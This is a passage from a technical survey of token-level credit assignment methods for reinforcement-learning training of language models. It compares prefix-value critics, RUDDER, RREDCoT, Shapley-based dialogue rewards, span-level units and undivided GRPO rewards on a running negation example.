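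Another option is to train a better critic, the model that predicts prefix values. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic several other answers to the same prompt, along with their rewards, so it can infer what earns a reward and how the policy tends to continue. The critic became more accurate as it saw more answers, and policies trained with it did better than policies trained directly on the same stored answers with GRPO. However, the critic needs a much longer input for every answer it scores.

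The critic must not have access to the rest of the text it is scoring. If it did, it could predict the final reward exactly at every token, and subtracting that prediction from the reward would leave nothing to learn from. To check this, Manvi and colleagues trained a critic with that access. Its training error fell to zero, and its values for individual tokens did not correlate with the normal critic's. Manvi and colleagues require any extra information the critic receives to be independent of the next token, given the prefix. SCAR's credit breaks a similar rule, since it depends on later words.

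A learned critic can misread a negation, just as a judge can. Zhang treats both as only proxies for a token's effect until someone has calibrated them against real continuations or interventions.

### Return-equivalence

The theory behind prefix differences predates language model training. *RUDDER* calls two reward placements return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected total reward under both, and proves that return-equivalent placements have the same best policies. SCAR meets this condition, but its updates can still point away from the best policy.

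*RUDDER* therefore defines an optimal redistribution by a stricter condition, that the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero after every token. Each token's reward then includes its full effect on the expected return. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when each expected reward is the difference between consecutive action values, which for text are prefix values. In the running example, the expected credit after "not" is (8 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.8)/15 = 0.

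RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final score at every time step and uses the changes in its predictions as rewards. A correction at the end makes these rewards add up to the actual score. RUDDER also considers Integrated Gradients for this purpose, but prefers prediction differences because gradient credit can depend on later steps. Mistaken predictions can still create false rewards. On 52 Atari games, PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone in 32 and reached higher final scores in 29.

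*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to reasoning models without training a predictor or generating extra text. The method starts from a correct reference answer and a worked solution. After each segment of the model's reasoning, it computes the probability the model assigns to the answer and to the solution. The segment's weight is the rescaled increase in these two probabilities, and it multiplies the update for the segment's tokens.

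After 500 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored higher with RREDCoT than with GRPO on four of five maths benchmarks, averaging 74.5% versus 72.2%. Training with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, so the comparison does not show which method is better for the same amount of compute. RREDCoT also needs a reference solution and undervalues good answers that take a different approach. This is a serious limit for reviews or essays, which can succeed in many ways.

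Ielanskyi and colleagues require the token weights within an answer to sum to 1, and argue that two variants of GRPO, BNPO and Dr. GRPO, change the optimal policy because their weights do not. BNPO divides every token's update by the number of tokens in the batch, and Dr. GRPO divides it by a fixed maximum length. The argument is doubtful because return-equivalence is a condition on rewards, while these weights multiply updates. With an undivided reward, the correct update gives every token a weight of 1, so the weights sum to the length of the answer. Dividing them all by the same constant only makes the step smaller. Dividing by each answer's length satisfies the researchers' condition, but it gives each token of a 100-token answer ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer, which changes the direction of the update. In their main experiment, the researchers divided the weights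 by the sum of their absolute values, so the weights summed to 1 only if none was negative.

Another of their results supports distinguishing attribution from credit. RREDCoT's weights correlated with credit estimated from continuations, particularly late in a solution, whereas leave-one-out scores mostly correlated with gradients. But their leave-one-out scores measured a segment's effect on the text after it, not on the reward, so the result provides little evidence about leave-one-out applied to a judge's score.

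### Shapley values from simulated dialogues

Shapley credit can also look ahead. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, train a 7-billion-parameter model for conversations such as negotiations, where each participant has a private goal. Their method credits whole utterances as follows:

1. Keep a subset of the model's utterances, together with the partner's replies to them.
2. Continue the conversation from there to the end, twice, with simulated speakers.
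3. Have a language model score the outcomes. The average is v(S).
4. Fit Shapley values with KernelSHAP, and rescale them so that the worst utterance in the dialogue gets 0 and the best gets 10.
5. Train a reward model to predict these numbers from the conversation so far and the new utterance.

Simulated endings replace the blanks that SCAR uses, so the scorer always receives a finished conversation. According to the paper, a dialogue with 16 utterances by the model requires about 196 simulations, but its formula gives 388 for 16 utterances and 196 for eight. Preparing and training the reward model took about 20 hours on two GPUs, after which training the policy required no more simulations.

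Feng and colleagues tested the two main components separately on 14 difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner. Scores for reaching the goal range from 0 to 10.

| Source of credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| A language model's own division of the outcome | 6.68 |
| Simulated futures, without Shapley values | 6.89 |
| Shapley values, without simulated futures | 6.96 |
| Both | 7.18 |

Each ingredient seems to help, though fourteen scenarios is a small sample for differences of this size. The third row is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, this variant used the full dialogue's outcome as the value of every subset, which, taken literally, would give every utterance zero credit.

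In one of the paper's cases, a seller admits that a dresser is missing a handle, then adds that the detached handle comes with it. Feng and colleagues report that their reward model scored this as a good move, while baseline models often scored the mention of a defect negatively. The result is encouraging, but it is a single example.

Simulated futures do not remove the bias in Shapley credit, because the average still includes conversations in which the earlier utterance never happened. If the simulations reproduced the scores from the running example, "good" after "not" would still get 0.1 and "bad" would still get −0.15. In the paper's worked example, four utterances have Shapley values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, and the rescaling gives the last one a reward of 0 although it helped. In a conversation where every utterance did harm, the rescaling would give the least harmful one 10. The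 rescaled rewards also no longer sum to the outcome, so return-equivalence fails.

### Larger units

Crediting "not good" as a single unit avoids having to divide the interaction between its two words. A concessive sentence can get its 0.8 in the same way. The words in a unit then share one number, so larger units give less information about each word, and if the unit is the whole text, the reward isn't divided at all.

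Assigning credit to spans of text requires choosing their boundaries. Cao and colleagues use a parser to identify phrases. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains models to write search and recommendation text, credits phrases such as "blue midi dress" and then distributes that credit among tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward among sentences and then among their tokens using nonnegative weights, so a sentence that spoils an otherwise good answer still receives a reward.

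Ai and colleagues cut the text where the policy's next-token predictions were most uncertain. This suits their method, which measures differences between prefixes, but it would be a poor way to group words for Shapley credit. If the policy gives "good" and "bad" similar probabilities after "not", the cut could fall there and separate "not" from the word it negates.

A parser would keep "not good" together and can find both clauses of a conditional, but it misses irony that spans two sentences. Grouping by measured interactions could detect such irony. However, it would require many more calls to the judge, and the groups would depend on the finished text.

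### Rewarding the word that completes a pair

Interaction terms could also serve as rewards directly. To keep a token's credit independent of what follows, each pure interaction has to go to the last of its members:

rₜ = Σ d(T), summed over every group T whose last part is t

This gives "good" 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and "bad" −1 + 1.7 = 0.7. In general, the sum equals the judge's score for the text up to and including t minus its score for the text before t. Computing this prefix difference directly takes one call to the judge per prefix, while computing it from the interaction terms takes up to 2ⁿ calls. The interaction terms would be useful only if a model of the judge that takes little compute already supplied them. An index that averages over the surrounding words, such as the Shapley interaction index, would not work, because it includes words the policy has yet to write.

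Nobody appears to have published a training method that rewards the words of a text in this way. The closest work concerns teams of agents. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) computes pure interactions for pairs and triples, but then converts them into Shapley values, which again divide each interaction equally among the agents involved. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) measures interactions between the roles of a search agent, such as reasoning and answering, and proposes using them to decide whether rewards should target single roles or combinations. Leave-one-out credit is no substitute because it counts joint effects more than once, a problem that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes for agents that learn from such credit.

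*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its agents act in turn and share a single reward. Each agent's credit is the change in expected reward when it acts, given the earlier agents' actions. This is a prefix difference with agents in place of tokens. To avoid extra reward calls, COSAC fits an additive model with one number per agent and action. Such a model fails when the value of one agent's action depends on an earlier agent's, much as the effect of "good" depends on "not". The paper therefore adds terms for pairs of actions and tests them on an XOR game, in which the effect of one action depends on the other. With these terms, COSAC could credit the interaction without further reward calls. This result may not carry over to text, which has far more possible pairs of words than a small team has pairs of actions.

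### Leaving the reward whole

When every token gets the same reward, the interaction between two words cannot be misassigned, because the reward is not divided between them. Every token of "not good" gets −1 and every token of "not bad" gets 0.5, so the policy learns to prefer "bad" after "not". In *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) restate the standard proof that subtracting any baseline fixed before the policy writes from the reward, and giving the result to every token, yields an update that on average follows the gradient of the expected reward. Their method weights tokens by how much the rest of the text changes the model's prediction at that position, and they acknowledge that this only optimises a surrogate for the expected reward.

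Undivided rewards are noisy. Suppose the rest of a long review adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the score. It would then take about 32 reviews with "not good" and 32 with "not bad" before the difference of 1.5 was twice its standard error. Prefix differences remove the noise from earlier text, and an accurate critic removes most of the rest. Undivided rewards also reinforce stray errors in good answers, as Lou and colleagues observed.

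For short texts, the noise may be acceptable. Zhang calls a single shared credit crude but workable for shorter texts, and Kazemnejad and colleagues note that methods that don't divide credit at all, including GRPO, often do well. A separate weakness of GRPO is that it learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. In one of the household simulations that Chen and colleagues ran, 49% of GRPO's recorded updates were zero for this reason. Exact ties should be rarer with a reward model, whose scores vary continuously, than with tasks that only succeed or fail.

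The table compares the remedies on the second part of each construction. The Shapley row assumes that simulated continuations reproduce the earlier invented scores.

| Remedy | Negation: "good" after "not" | Concession: complaint after praise | Irony: praise after bad news | Conditional: claim after its condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix differences | −0.8, correct | −0.2, correct | −1, correct | 1, correct |
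| Shapley values with simulated futures | 0.1, wrong sign | −0.6, too harsh | 0, no penalty | 0, no reward |
| Larger units | Correct if the phrase is one unit | Correct if the sentence is one unit | Correct only if a unit spans both sentences | Correct if both clauses are one unit |
| Undivided reward | Correct on average, but noisy | Correct on average, but noisy | Correct on average, but noisy | Correct on average, but noisy |
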